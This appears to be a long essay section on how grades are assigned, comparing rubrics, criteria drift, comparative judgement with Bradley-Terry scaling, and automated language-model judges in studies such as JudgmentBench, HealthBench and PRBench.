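Lecturers who rely on standards in their heads may not all have the same ones. In *Let's stop the pretence of consistent marking*, Bloxham, den Outer and colleagues (2016) studied 24 experienced assessors in four subjects using a form of the repertory grid, a method from psychology in which people name the qualities that distinguish one item from another and score the items on them. The assessors differed in which criteria they chose, how they ranked them and how they scored work on them. These differences give reason to doubt a belief that Bloxham and Boyd report in *Accountability in grading student work*, which also studied twelve lecturers. Those lecturers believed that academic standards were established and shared.

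For the question about the father, one marker might never think of his wishes, while another might consider them but rank them below the woman's job. A third might put them first but decide that the single blunt question in Reply B isn't enough. If markers use a rubric to decide grades, its list of criteria can settle the first difference and its points can settle the second, but the third remains a matter of judgement. Markers with different criteria can still give similar grades, because good work is often good in several ways.

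### When the jury already knows the grade

In fine art, lecturers often grade together in the studio. Orr (2010), in *We kind of try to merge our own experience with the objectivity*, interviewed twelve of them from six English universities. One called the criteria "anchors" but said it wasn't always possible to point to a criterion in the work. Another said the group went back to the written criteria when they couldn't resolve an argument over marks. The same lecturer had sat in on moderation meetings at several institutions and found that people rarely had the criteria in front of them. Orr also quotes Bell's remark that criteria in design education have the status of "small print on an insurance claim", which nobody reads until there is a dispute.

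Orr argues that such grading can still be rigorous, because the lecturers develop their connoisseurship by assessing work together. One lecturer found it odd that their grades were so close to those of some colleagues. But interviews are weak evidence of how people grade, and Orr says the study did not aim to identify how lecturers "really assess".

*Implicit and Explicit Assessment in Music Performance* (Lindeskog, 2022), a master's thesis, draws on interviews with ten staff at a Dutch conservatory that had eight criteria for assessing performances. Six of the staff liked having explicit criteria, but none of those six could name all eight.

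Two of the ten described juries elsewhere, for example at music competitions, that had to score each part of a performance and combine the scores by formula. One reported choosing the separate scores to produce the grade the performance would have received anyway. The other had disagreed when the formula put one performer above another, and had begun working backwards from the desired grade to the scores, which "felt a bit unnatural".

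Lindeskog's abstract describes this as adjusting the weights, but in the interviews the jurors changed the scores and left the formula alone. Changing the scores is harder to detect because the completed form follows the rules exactly. Two recollections can't show how common the practice is or whether it made the results worse. The juror who disagreed with the formula may have been right about the performers.

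### Teachers who followed a rubric they disliked

Other markers do change their grades to fit a rubric. Jeong (2015), in *Rubrics in the classroom*, studied five experienced teachers of English at a Korean university. They first rated 20 short student essays on a six-point scale without a rubric and wrote down their reasons. Later, during an interview, each teacher rated five of the essays again using a rubric that Jeong had designed to favour ideas and the "author's voice" over grammar.

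Of the 25 ratings, 18 changed. Four teachers said their attention had moved from errors to content. The fifth, whom Jeong calls Susan, had always put ideas first, but she found the rubric's lowest levels more lenient than her own. Two teachers thought the rubric was a poor fit for such short essays, and two others disliked having grammar and punctuation in one criterion, but they all tried to follow it. Susan said she tells students that their grade came from the rubric, not from her.

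The rubric may not have caused all 18 changes. No group rated the essays twice without one to show how many ratings would have changed anyway. All five teachers rated the same two essays both times, and the published averages show that those ten ratings rose by a total of 11 points. The other 15 ratings rose by a net total of one point, although at least eight of them changed. Jeong suggests that an essay with weak grammar and strong ideas could gain from the rubric, which might explain why the ratings of the two shared essays rose so much.

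The teachers were also working with the researcher who had written the rubric, so they had more reason to follow it than a teacher marking a large batch of essays alone. Jeong describes a contrasting study by Rezaei and Lovorn, in which inexperienced raters used a rubric that gave 75% of the weight to organisation and content and 10% to mechanics. Mechanics still strongly influenced their scores. Jeong thinks experience may explain the difference, but the two studies also used different essays.

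### What agreement between completed rubrics can hide

A completed rubric may therefore record a judgement that the marker reached by other means. Suppose two markers each decide that Reply A deserves 7 out of 10 and then fill in the rows to match:

| Criterion | Marker 1 | Marker 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Takes up what the father himself wants | 3 | 0 |
| Deals with the falls | 2 | 2 |
| Weighs the effect on her job and marriage | 2 | 2 |
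| Offers an alternative to moving him in | 0 | 2 |
| Suggests a step she could reverse | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 7 |

The markers' totals agree perfectly, but they disagree on three of the five criteria. The totals agree because of the markers' first impressions, but anyone who compared only the totals would conclude that the rubric had made the marking consistent.

Comparing the rows would reveal this case, but not markers who share an impression and also justify it in the same way. Markers can also agree without a rubric. One member of the conservatory staff recalled a session in which four or five colleagues listened to extracts from old exams and suggested grades. That person estimated that the suggestions matched the original grades about 90% of the time.

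Filling in the rows afterwards also removes the benefit of averaging, because all five scores carry the error of one impression.

Markers can't always be deciding on a grade first and then filling in the rubric to match. In the Munich experiment, the points scheme nearly halved the average spread of grades for a script, and there would have been little reason for the spread to shrink if the eight markers had worked that way. Their scheme gave points for particular parts of a legal solution, and those points may be harder to adjust to fit a chosen grade than a score for a broad criterion such as "quality of argument".

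Researchers could test whether overall impressions affect criterion scores by giving each criterion to a different marker, who never sees the other scores. If the combined totals differed sharply from those of markers who used the whole rubric, overall impressions would be a likely cause.

### Criteria drift

Markers may also change the criteria as they read. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) observed this in people grading a language model's output and called it criteria drift.

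The EvalGen tool helps developers create automatic checks. GPT-4 suggests criteria, which the developer can edit. While the developer grades sample outputs as good or bad, the tool writes several versions of a check for each criterion, either as code or as instructions to an automated judge. It then selects the version that best matches the developer's grades.

Nine practitioners with experience building language-model systems each tried the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The researchers supplied a task in which GPT-3.5-Turbo had to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets, without extracting hashtags, and describe each person or thing in a sentence. Participants could change the task, and one did.

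Grading helped the participants work out what their criteria were, even though they needed criteria to grade. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants at first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun. After seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns.

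Another participant noticed that some outputs contained "#Nike" and others just "Nike", and became unsure what the rule about hashtags should forbid. "I think it's hard to know until you see it," the participant said. One person twice failed an output just to stay consistent with earlier grades.

Teachers had noticed something similar long before. Shankar and colleagues cite earlier work on instructors who update their rubrics as they grade, and Sadler's emergent criteria are much the same idea. Automation raised a new concern, because a developer who writes criteria once and has an automated judge apply them to thousands of outputs may never read enough outputs to notice what the criteria leave out.

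Five of nine is 56%, but even if the nine were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 21% to 86%. They were also volunteers who had answered a Twitter post about this problem, and most of them were grading a task someone else had chosen. The study shows that criteria drift happens, but not how common it is or whether the later criteria were better than the first ones.

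Shankar and colleagues go further and conclude that nobody can completely determine the criteria before people have judged outputs. They also doubt that drift would stop if people had more time, but 40-minute sessions can't establish that it would continue. The observations fit equally well with criteria that settle after two hours, and they acknowledge that participants had little time for repeated revision.

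### Before or after reading a sample

If criteria depend on the outputs, a new model or a reworded prompt can make an existing rubric incomplete. Criteria drift is therefore a good reason to distrust a rubric that nobody has revised since the model changed. It is a weaker argument for overall judgement, because a marker with no written criteria can drift too, and the change is harder to notice.

The other interpretation is that people should write the rubric after looking at some responses. The two participants who graded responses before choosing criteria found it very useful to do so, and another said the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples first.

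Even 20 outputs may be too few. If a fault occurs in 5% of outputs, a person who reads 10 has a 40% chance of seeing it at least once, compared with 64% for 20 outputs and 95% for 60. The two who graded first had read only 5 to 10 outputs before choosing criteria, so it isn't surprising that one of them was among the five whose criteria later changed. Some of what looks like endless drift may just come from small samples.

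Reading more responses helps with some changes to a rubric and could make others worse. A marker who learns from Reply B that the tablet may be causing the falls has found something that was relevant before they noticed it. The participant who was unsure about "#Nike" had found an ambiguity in the wording. Both discoveries are good reasons to revise the rubric.

The change from "all" proper nouns to "most" is harder to assess, because the first rule may have been too strict or the participants may have become used to the model's mistakes. Similarly, someone who reads forty replies that all ignore the tablet could start to treat a medical review as optional.

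The drift study therefore supports writing the rubric after reading a sample of responses more than it supports grading without a rubric. But the person revising the rubric should not relax a criterion just because most responses fail it.

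## Comparative judgement against rubrics

The lecturers who thought aloud while marking also compared students with one another. Comparative judgement relies only on such comparisons, so judges choose the better piece of work in each pair and give no marks.

Comparative judgement avoids some problems with rubrics. Nobody has to list the criteria in advance, so a judge who realises from Reply B that the tablet matters can take it into account at once. Judges also don't add up points, so no formula can give the father's wishes the wrong weight. It is harder to establish whether the resulting scale is more accurate than a rubric score.

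### From Thurstone to Pollitt

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone worked out the theory of comparative judgement in the 1920s. He assumed that a piece of work makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that a judge prefers whichever piece makes the stronger impression at that moment. Chance will often reverse the decision when two pieces are close in quality, but rarely when they are far apart, so the share of decisions going each way shows how far apart they are.

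In *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment*, Bramley and Wheadon (2015) credit Alastair Pollitt with introducing the method to educational assessment, in work that began in the early 1990s.

Supporters of comparative judgement argue that people are much better at comparing things than at rating them one at a time. No More Marking's *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?* illustrates this with a game using eight shades of purple. Most people get fewer than half right when they judge each shade alone, but all of them right when they compare shades. One commenter objected that teachers have spent years learning what good writing looks like, whereas nobody has trained to rate shades of purple. The objection is fair, and only experiments with real work can answer it.

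Judges can still use criteria in comparative judgement. Richard Kimbell, a professor at Goldsmiths, University of London, describes a project in which 28 teachers each made 120 decisions about 350 digital portfolios, mostly of design work. The teachers discussed beforehand which qualities mattered, but instead of scoring them, they decided which of two portfolios had the better mix. One teacher had been frustrated in ordinary marking by excellent work that didn't meet the examination board's criteria.

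The 28 teachers made 3,360 decisions, but 350 portfolios can form 61,075 pairs. The teachers therefore never compared most pairs, and the other results had to be estimated with a model.

### A scale from 45 comparisons

The usual choice is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952. It gives each piece of work i a strength θᵢ, and the probability that i beats j is

P(i beats j) = exp(θᵢ) / [exp(θᵢ) + exp(θⱼ)]

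The probability that piece i beats piece j depends only on the difference between their strengths, θᵢ − θⱼ, which equals the natural logarithm of the odds that i wins. If the strengths are equal, each piece wins half the time.

Suppose 15 people compare each pair of three replies to the woman's question: A, B and the two-sentence D.

| Pair | Result | Odds | Difference in strength |
|---|---|---|---|
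| B against D | B wins 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| D against A | D wins 10 to 5 | 2 to 1 | ln 2 = 0.69 |
| B against A | B wins 12 to 3 | 4 to 1 | ln 4 = 1.39 |

The first two differences add up to the third, so one scale fits all 45 decisions. If we set the average strength to zero, B gets 0.69, D gets 0 and A gets −0.69. Real decisions rarely fit one scale exactly, so the software calculates the strengths that make the observed decisions most probable.

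If nobody had compared B with A, the model would still have predicted from the other two rows that B wins 80% of the time. Such predictions make it possible to rank 350 portfolios without comparing every pair. But they assume that all judges share a single scale from worse to better. Readers who value warmth and readers who value ideas, like those in the 1961 study of 53 readers, disagree about what makes one piece better than another, and the model averages their judgements into a scale that neither group holds.

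The scale also has no natural zero. If all three replies were dangerous, B could still get 0.69.

### How many comparisons each script needs

Researchers usually report scale separation reliability, which Bramley and Wheadon describe as the proportion of true variance in the estimated strengths:

SSR = (variance of the estimated strengths − average squared standard error) / variance of the estimated strengths

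If the strengths have a variance of 1 and the average squared standard error is 0.2, the reliability is 0.80. This is the reliability of the scale that all the judges produced together, and one judge's decisions would be much less reliable.

*A meta-analysis on the reliability of comparative judgement* (Verhavert, Bouwer and colleagues, 2019) covered 49 assessments. Reaching a reliability of 0.70 took 10 to 14 comparisons per piece of work, and reaching 0.90 took 26 to 37. Each comparison involves two pieces, so 100 essays would need 500 to 700 comparisons in total for 0.70 and 1,300 to 1,850 for 0.90.

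Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, collected 101 datasets from several disciplines and concluded that ten comparisons per item are generally enough. They also concluded that researchers can use scale separation reliability as a stand-in for agreement between groups of judges, but should require 0.8 instead of the customary 0.7. Ten comparisons would usually fall short of 0.8 by Verhavert and colleagues' figures, so the two analyses don't quite agree on how many to collect.

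### How adaptive pairing inflates reliability

Comparing an excellent essay with a terrible one provides very little information, because the result is predictable. Pollitt therefore proposed adaptive comparative judgement, in which software uses the results so far to pair essays of similar strength. Published studies then reported very high reliabilities from few comparisons, including 0.95 in Kimbell's project.

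Bramley and Wheadon showed by simulation that adaptive pairing can inflate the statistic. They got values above 0.8 even from random data.

Suppose, for example, that no essay is better than another and every judge decides by tossing a coin. After a few rounds, some essays will have won most of their comparisons by luck. The software treats them as strong and pairs them with one another. From then on they win only about half their comparisons, but their estimates stay high because their opponents' estimates are also high. They rarely meet the unlucky essays in the comparisons that would expose the mistake, so the early luck ends up looking like a real difference in quality.

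Adaptive pairing also inflated reliability with real judges. In *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, Vitello and Bramley (2017) ran an adaptive study of English essays that reported a reliability of 0.97. They then had a subset of the essays compared in every possible pairing, which rules out selective pairing. The reliability was 0.82, so error accounted for 18% of the variance, not 3%. A separate study without adaptive pairing reported a reliability of only 0.70, yet its scale correlated slightly better with the principal examiner's marks.

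Kimbell's later paper, *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement*, recounts the dispute and describes the software team's remedy. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), the company Digital Assess made its pairing less adaptive because of the criticism, and No More Marking stopped investigating its own adaptive scheme.

### Comparative judgement in English examinations and schools

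Ofqual, which regulates examinations in England, became interested in comparative judgement because long answers test important skills but are hard to mark. In *Marking reliability studies 2017*, Holmes, Black and Morin compared marking with methods that produce a rank order directly. Schools Week's *New method of exams marking could transform teachers' workload* quotes their conclusion that paired comparison can match the "predictive accuracy of double marking" in significantly less time.

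No More Marking's *Comparative Judgement is a better predictor of marks than marking* gives more detail on the Ofqual results. The company, which sells comparative judgement to schools, interprets them as showing that four judgements per script match single marking and five match double marking. If the Spearman-Brown formula holds, the meta-analysis implies a reliability of only 0.40 to 0.48 from four comparisons, so either Ofqual's judges were unusually consistent or the single marking was poor. The company also claims that reliability then keeps rising "exponentially", which is impossible because reliability cannot exceed 1.

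A more basic problem with comparing five judgements to one mark is that the five may come from different people, and averaging over people would improve almost any method. Benton and Gallacher, in *Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?*, suggest that comparative judgement may mostly be a way of doing this averaging, with "which is better?" serving as a very simple marking scheme. A fair test would give both methods the same total time, for example by averaging quick overall marks from several people. Averaging made the law professors' grades in the 1968 study very reliable without any comparisons.

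No More Marking reports that it has assessed nearly three million pieces of writing since 2017. It now also uses automated judges and recommends that they make 90% of the decisions. By its own figures, these judges agree with people about 80% of the time, while people agree with one another about 85% of the time.

Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how much the paired essays differed in quality, because agreement is easy when one essay is clearly better. The company also says that every large disagreement so far was the human's mistake, mostly because of handwriting, but nobody independent appears to have checked this. If the company is right, comparing essays does not stop people from rewarding neat handwriting.

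### Fifty-one lawyers and thirty legal tasks

Few experiments have tested comparative judgement against rubrics using the same experts and the same work. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did so with 51 lawyers, who had a median of ten years' experience. Eleven worked at large American firms, and the data company Snorkel AI recruited the other 40.

The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers. One was to write counterarguments to a summary judgment brief, and another was to write a checklist for a share purchase. Each task had its own rubric of 2 to 26 criteria, written by legal experts and reviewed by others. Some criteria deducted points for faults such as invented or irrelevant material.

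The researchers needed a standard of quality that came from neither method, so they had a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, write answers at three set levels. They told it to be "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" on all six dimensions of quality: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgement and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level for every task.

For each task, a lawyer received one answer at each level without knowing which was which. The lawyer either scored all three with the rubric or compared every pair, with no ties allowed. The lawyers alternated methods from task to task and never used both on the same task, so they could not adjust rubric scores to match a preference they had already stated. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons.

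| | Comparisons | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank correlation with the intended order | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual pairs in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Tasks with good above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time for one score or comparison | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

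The first row and the three rows about tasks pool the judgements of all the lawyers who worked on a task. For comparisons, the researchers computed Bradley-Terry strengths for the three levels, and for rubrics they averaged the scores. The second row treats each lawyer's decisions separately and counts tied rubric scores as half right.

Whether comparing saves time depends on how many answers there are. Three answers require three rubric scores or three comparisons, so comparing is quicker because each comparison takes less time than a rubric score. But if each answer in a large set has to appear in ten comparisons, that works out to five comparisons per answer, since each one covers two answers. At the lawyers' median speed, five comparisons take 9.6 minutes, twice as long as one rubric score.

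### Why 0.908 and 66.9% describe the same lawyers

Individual lawyers comparing two answers agreed with the intended order only 66.9% of the time, but pooling their comparisons produced a rank correlation of 0.908. Lawyers compared each pair of levels in each task 17 times on average. If 17 lawyers are each right 66.9% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority will be right about 93% of the time. In the experiment, pooling the comparisons put 82 of the 90 pairs (91%) in the intended order.

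Pooling improves accuracy much less when a method starts close to chance. If each judgement is right 54.2% of the time, a majority vote of 17 would be right about 64% of the time. The pooled rubric scores got 51 of 90 pairs right, or 57%.

Yang and colleagues explain that with more lawyers, the comparisons would approach a perfect correlation even if each lawyer were only slightly better than chance, as long as their errors were independent. More rubric scores would instead settle on the average the rubric gives each level, so if those averages put the levels in the wrong order, adding markers would only make that order more certain.

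The rank correlation also exaggerates differences because there are only three levels. Without ties it can take four values: 1 for the right order, 0.5 if two neighbours have changed places, −0.5 if all three levels are out of place, and −1 if the order is reversed. Random orders average 0, so 0.150 means that the rubric rankings were barely better than random. But the correlation reflects only the order of the pooled judgements, not the size of the gaps between them. An average score of 14.0 for the good answers and 14.1 for the intermediate ones would lower a task's correlation as much as a gap of five points.

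The first row of the table applies to ranking three models with a large panel of experts. The second row, where the advantage is 12.7 percentage points, applies to having a single lawyer compare two drafts. Two lawyers who compared the same two levels on the same task favoured the same level only 55.3% of the time, although they usually saw different versions of the answers.

### Longer answers

The better answers were also longer. The excellent ones were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and always choosing the longer answer would have matched the intended order in 99.3% of comparisons.

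The lawyers weren't following that rule, or they would have done much better than 66.9%. A larger difference in length didn't make them more likely to choose the higher-level answer either. But length could still have influenced them, so Yang and colleagues ran a second experiment. Twelve of the lawyers returned to judge pairs they had seen before. The excellent answer was the same, but Claude had rewritten the other one to be longer than the excellent one, by about as much as it had been shorter before. If the excellent answer had 1,000 words and the intermediate one 500, the new version would have about 1,500.

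Before the change, these lawyers chose the excellent answer 70.3% of the time. Afterwards they chose it 43.7% of the time, so they preferred the supposedly worse answer.

A simple model separates the influence of length, L, from everything else, Q:

before: 0.5 + Q + L = 0.703
after: 0.5 + Q − L = 0.437

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives L = 0.133, and adding them gives Q = 0.070. Length accounts for about 66% of the original 0.203 advantage above chance, but the uncertainty is large, with a 95% interval of 6% to 57% for the remaining share.

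With length balanced, the model predicts that the lawyers would choose the excellent answer 57% of the time, close to the rubrics' 54.2%, although the two figures come from different sets of answers. A majority vote of 17 lawyers, each right 57% of the time, would be right about 72% of the time instead of 93%. The follow-up collected only comparisons, so we don't know how the rubrics would have ranked the rewritten answers.

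Yang and colleagues reply that longer legal answers may be better because it takes space to cover exceptions and competing interpretations. The rewriting may also have changed more than length. An answer with 1,000 extra words could contain useful analysis missing from the short version, and the lawyers would then have been right to change their minds.

When the researchers compared the rubric scores of excellent and intermediate answers criterion by criterion, the two got the same points in 75.4% of cases. The excellent answer got more in 14.1% and fewer in 10.5%, so doubling the length earned very few extra points. Either the additional words were mostly padding, or they contained depth for which the rubrics had no criteria. The scores fit both explanations, which support opposite conclusions about which method was right. A panel of lawyers could help to decide by marking which of the additional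 passages a client would need.

Differences by experience give another reason to doubt the intended order. Lawyers with four to seven years in practice matched it in 74.3% of comparisons, but those with twenty years or more did so in only 55.7%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, and they may have hurried, but they may also have been less impressed by long answers.

### Levels that moved together, and rubrics nobody had tried out

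Nagl objects that the three levels changed every quality at once. Real answers usually have mixed strengths. One may be precise but shallow, and another thorough but hard to follow. A judge can easily form an overall preference when one answer is meant to be better in every respect, but this is much harder when the judge has to weigh precision against other qualities.

Yang and colleagues also tested generated answers with mixed profiles, for example excellent on some dimensions and intermediate on others. GPT-5.4 judged 1,500 pairs both by comparison and by rubric. Comparisons matched the intended order 58% of the time and rubrics 45%, and they detected no change in the advantage of comparisons. They accept that this doesn't show how people would judge such answers. The researchers also assumed that all six dimensions are equally important, which is the sort of decision about weights that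 comparative judgement is supposed to avoid.

Nagl also points out that nobody had validated the rubrics against graded answers. Real answers differ in which legal issues they cover, and rubrics are good at detecting those differences. Here all three answers came from the same model, using the same documents, so they may have covered much the same issues. A rubric that checks whether an answer mentions a particular clause can't distinguish three answers that all mention it.

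Yang and colleagues' replies to this are only partly convincing. Human rubric scores were spread over the whole range, so the rubrics were not simply too easy. Removing the deductions made little difference to the human results. In a sample of five rubrics, 67 of the 84 criteria matched one of the six dimensions, but most of those matched completeness, which leaves little for nuance or judgement. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that other rubrics might do better. Their experiment is strong evidence against using these rubrics to rank these answers, but weaker evidence against rubrics in general.

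### Automated judges in the same experiment

Yang and colleagues gave the same work to eight automated judges. All eight matched the intended order more often when they compared answers than when they used the rubric. GPT-5.4 matched it in 59.9% of comparisons and 42.7% of pairs scored with the rubric, and Claude Opus 4.8 matched it in 89.0% and 46.5%.

GPT-5.4's rubric scores ordered the answers worse than chance because of the deductions. Its average award for good points rose from 9.4 for intermediate answers to 9.9 for good and 10.3 for excellent ones, but its average deduction also rose, from 1.9 to 2.3 to 3.0. The average totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the order was right much more often. The deductions may have been unfair, since a longer answer has more room for mistakes, or they may have been correct, if the excellent answers contained more invented material.

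Claude's 89.0% is far above the lawyers' 66.9%, but this doesn't show that Claude is a better judge of legal work. A judge that always chose the longer answer would have reached 99.3%. Claude might also be recognising signs of quality that an earlier Claude model produces on request.

Results for the two OpenAI models suggest that superficial features matter in comparative judgements. GPT-5.4-mini matched the intended order in 70.2% of comparisons, more often than GPT-5.4, but its preferences were easier to predict from features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, these predictions scored 0.75 for GPT-5.4-mini, 0.67 for the lawyers and 0.57 for GPT-5.4.

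Pairwise judges also have a position bias, as Nagl notes. This is easier to deal with than a preference for length. Suppose a judge chooses Reply B over Reply A 90% of the time when B comes first, but only 50% when B comes second. If A always comes first, the two look equally good. If each reply comes first half the time, B wins 70% of the time, which understates B's lead but correctly ranks B above A. Running every pair in both orders achieves this balance but doubles the number of judgements.

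Changing the order of the answers will not remove a preference for length, because an answer's length is the same in any position. The developer has to produce new answers of different lengths, as Yang and colleagues did, and these may also differ in other ways.

### No reasons and no fixed standard

A completed rubric could show the woman who asked about her father that Reply A ignored his wishes, whereas a comparative judgement scale would show her only that A got −0.69. Nagl considers this lack of explanation a serious obstacle to using comparative judgement in German law examinations, where candidates have a right to the essential reasons for their grade. Yang and colleagues agree that rubrics are better for explaining and checking a result, and suggest that a rubric could guide comparisons without producing the score.

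Judges can write comments as they compare, but a student whose answer was compared ten times would get ten sets of comments, each relative to a different answer. A judge could instead compare two answers on one criterion at a time, which gives reasons but brings back the list of criteria. Adding a rubric to comparison also does not guarantee better scores. Nagl cites a study of four American law-school exams in which an automated judge that used the professor's rubric to compare answers with each other did no better than one that used it to score each answer.

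The lack of a fixed standard is easier to correct. Reply B's 0.69 depends on the other replies in the set, and if two better replies were added, B's score would fall even though B had not changed. Including some old work with known strengths in the new comparisons puts the old and new scores on the same scale. No More Marking links its assessments so that schools can compare scores over time, and *How are standard-maintaining activities based on Comparative Judgement affected by mismarking* (Williamson, 2022) describes how examination boards use comparisons to help keep standards the same from one exam series to the next.

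Comparative judgement places scripts on a scale, but somebody must still decide where the pass mark falls. Judges of a law exam could make two hundred comparisons and establish that one script is better than another without considering whether either writer is fit to practise law.

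## Automated judges with and without a rubric

An automated judge can choose between two replies without a written standard, but a judge that gives marks needs some standard to mark against. It can rely on what it learned in training, or the developer can give it a model answer or an expert's rubric, or tell it to write its own rubric first. These kinds of guidance have very different effects.

### Criteria written by professionals

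OpenAI's HealthBench (Arora, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tests how well chatbots reply in conversations about health. Physicians wrote separate criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion positive or negative points. An automated judge decides which criteria the reply meets. According to *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), HealthBench has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria, about ten per conversation.

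HealthBench scores each reply with the weighted formula given earlier, but it keeps negative scores when averaging the replies and limits only the average to between 0 and 1. If a harmful reply scores −0.2 and another scores 0.6, the average is 0.20. It would be 0.30 if the harmful reply counted as 0.

Nagl reports that on 34 "consensus" criteria, the judge GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as the physicians agreed with one another. This is encouraging, but criteria that physicians had already agreed on are probably clearer than the other 48,000 or so.

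PRBench applies the same approach to law and finance. Its 182 professionals wrote 1,100 questions and 19,356 criteria. For each criterion, the writer chose one of six levels, from "critically important" to "critically detrimental", and then a number within that level's range. Essential criteria are worth 8 to 10 points and optional extras 1 to 3. Advising a medical review of the father's new tablet might be worth 9 points, and suggesting a trial stay might be worth 2.

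To choose a judge, Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and several automated judges mark each criterion as met or not met in two chatbots' answers to 101 of the questions. The average kappa with the experts was 0.603 for o4-mini, 0.605 for GPT-4.1 and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the two experts. On a second measure of agreement, the F1 score, the experts were slightly ahead of all three judges. The differences between the experts and the two better judges are too small to rank them, and the researchers picked o4-mini because it was cheaper.

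An automated judge may agree with an expert as often as a second expert does and still not be very reliable. All of these kappas fall below Krippendorff's threshold of 0.67. However, a total over the 16 or 17 criteria in a typical PRBench rubric should be steadier than a verdict on a single criterion.

The PRBench comparison is at least like for like, because it measures both single judges and single experts against single experts. Nagl describes a legal research benchmark in which automated judges reached a kappa of 0.71 to 0.73 with the majority verdict of three attorneys, while the attorneys reached only 0.64 with one another. That doesn't show that the judges were better. If a judge and three attorneys each get 90% of verdicts right, with independent errors, any two of them will agree 82% of the time. The attorneys' majority will be right 97% of the time, so the judge will agree with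 it 88% of the time, despite being no more accurate than each attorney.

Results for student work are similar. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues, 2026) used 631 German responses in economics and medicine, which two to five people had rated on a total of 103 criteria. When the best combination of model and prompt replaced one of those people, agreement stayed the same or rose on 91 criteria. But the study tried 523 prompt configurations across 15 models, and the best of so many will look better than it is if the same ratings are used both to choose it and to test it.

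### What agreement on single criteria leaves out

None of these figures measures whether a rubric rewards good replies. Two doctors and an automated judge would easily agree on every row for Reply C, the five stock sentences that scored 10 out of 10 under the original rubric, and all three would give this poor reply full marks.

Agreement between the judge and experts on single criteria shows whether the judge interprets the rubric as the experts do. It doesn't show whether a reply that meets the criteria gives good advice, which also depends on how many points each criterion carries and what the rubric omits. For example, agreement would be even higher with a rubric that only checked whether the reply had more than three paragraphs.

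Akyürek and colleagues had an independent expert review each finished rubric and mark every criterion "agree" or "disagree". The experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. With about 17 criteria in a rubric, that leaves roughly one disputed criterion per question. This check can find a wrong criterion, but it's much worse at finding a missing one, because the expert marks only the criteria already listed. Akyürek and colleagues instructed PRBench's rubric writers to cover every aspect of a perfect response, but this review can't establish that they did.

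A better test would be to ask other experts, without showing them the rubric, which of two answers they would rather send to a client, and then compare their choices with the rubric totals. The lawyers in JudgmentBench judged whole answers this way, and the rubric totals barely matched the intended order. Agreement on individual criteria could still have been high.

### Removing the criteria, then the model answer

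HealthBench and PRBench compare judges with people, but both have the rubric, so the comparisons cannot show what the rubric contributes. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, Lin (2026) tested grading without the rubric, using 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national examinations. Two language models, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered all the questions, and the same six configurations then marked the answers.

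Lin first compares questions for which the examining board had published marking criteria with questions for which it had not. The intraclass correlation between judges was 0.94 to 0.98 with published criteria and 0.47 without. This doesn't show that criteria double the reliability of automated marking, because the two kinds of question may differ in other ways.

Lin warns against this conclusion. The questions without criteria were mostly free writing, so they differ from the other questions in more than the lack of a rubric. The judges also disagreed no more about their answers. The average gap between the highest and lowest mark for an answer was 0.080 of full marks without criteria, compared with 0.092 and 0.085 on the two groups of questions with more detailed criteria. But the answers' average marks were closer together without criteria, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared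 with 0.22 to 0.28 with criteria.

The correlation therefore fell even though the judges' errors were no larger. Calculated from Lin's figures, the typical error of one judge was about 0.04 of full marks without criteria and 0.05 or 0.06 with detailed criteria.

The better experiment used the same questions and answers throughout. Lin took twelve questions that had criteria and removed the guidance in two steps.

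| What the judge had | Intraclass correlation |
|---|---|
| Official answer and criteria | 0.880 |
| Official answer only | 0.888 |
| Neither | 0.628 |

Removing the criteria made no measurable difference to reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the judges disagree more and raised the average mark by 7.4% of full marks. Extra reasoning effort also began to help, because a judge without the answer has to work it out. On a mathematics question and a civics question that the judges could solve themselves, the marks still separated good answers from bad ones. On questions that they could check only against the official answer, the spread fell to about a third of its previous size.

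Lin's title is misleading if "rubric" means a set of criteria. Lin uses the word for the whole marking standard, including the official answer, which accounted for nearly all of the standard's effect.

The official answer couldn't do this for every question, because three of the twelve were writing tasks for which the board publishes none. Without the criteria, the judge had nothing to mark those against. On essays, the marks for the six models' work stayed within 0.04 of one another even when the judge had a rubric with 26 levels. The models may write equally well, or the judges may be unable to tell good prose from mediocre. Lin had no human markers who could settle this. Of the tasks Lin tested, these are the closest to the woman's question about her father, so we learn little from the experiment about whether a rubric would help with hers.

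### When a model answer helps and when it misleads

The mathematics question fits a wider pattern in which a model answer helps most when the judge would have got the question wrong. Nagl cites research in which judges without a model answer agreed with experts only on questions they could answer themselves. Baumartz and colleagues describe a study by Kortemeyer in which GPT-4 marked short answers about equally well with and without a model answer. The two results are compatible if GPT-4 already knew most of the answers.

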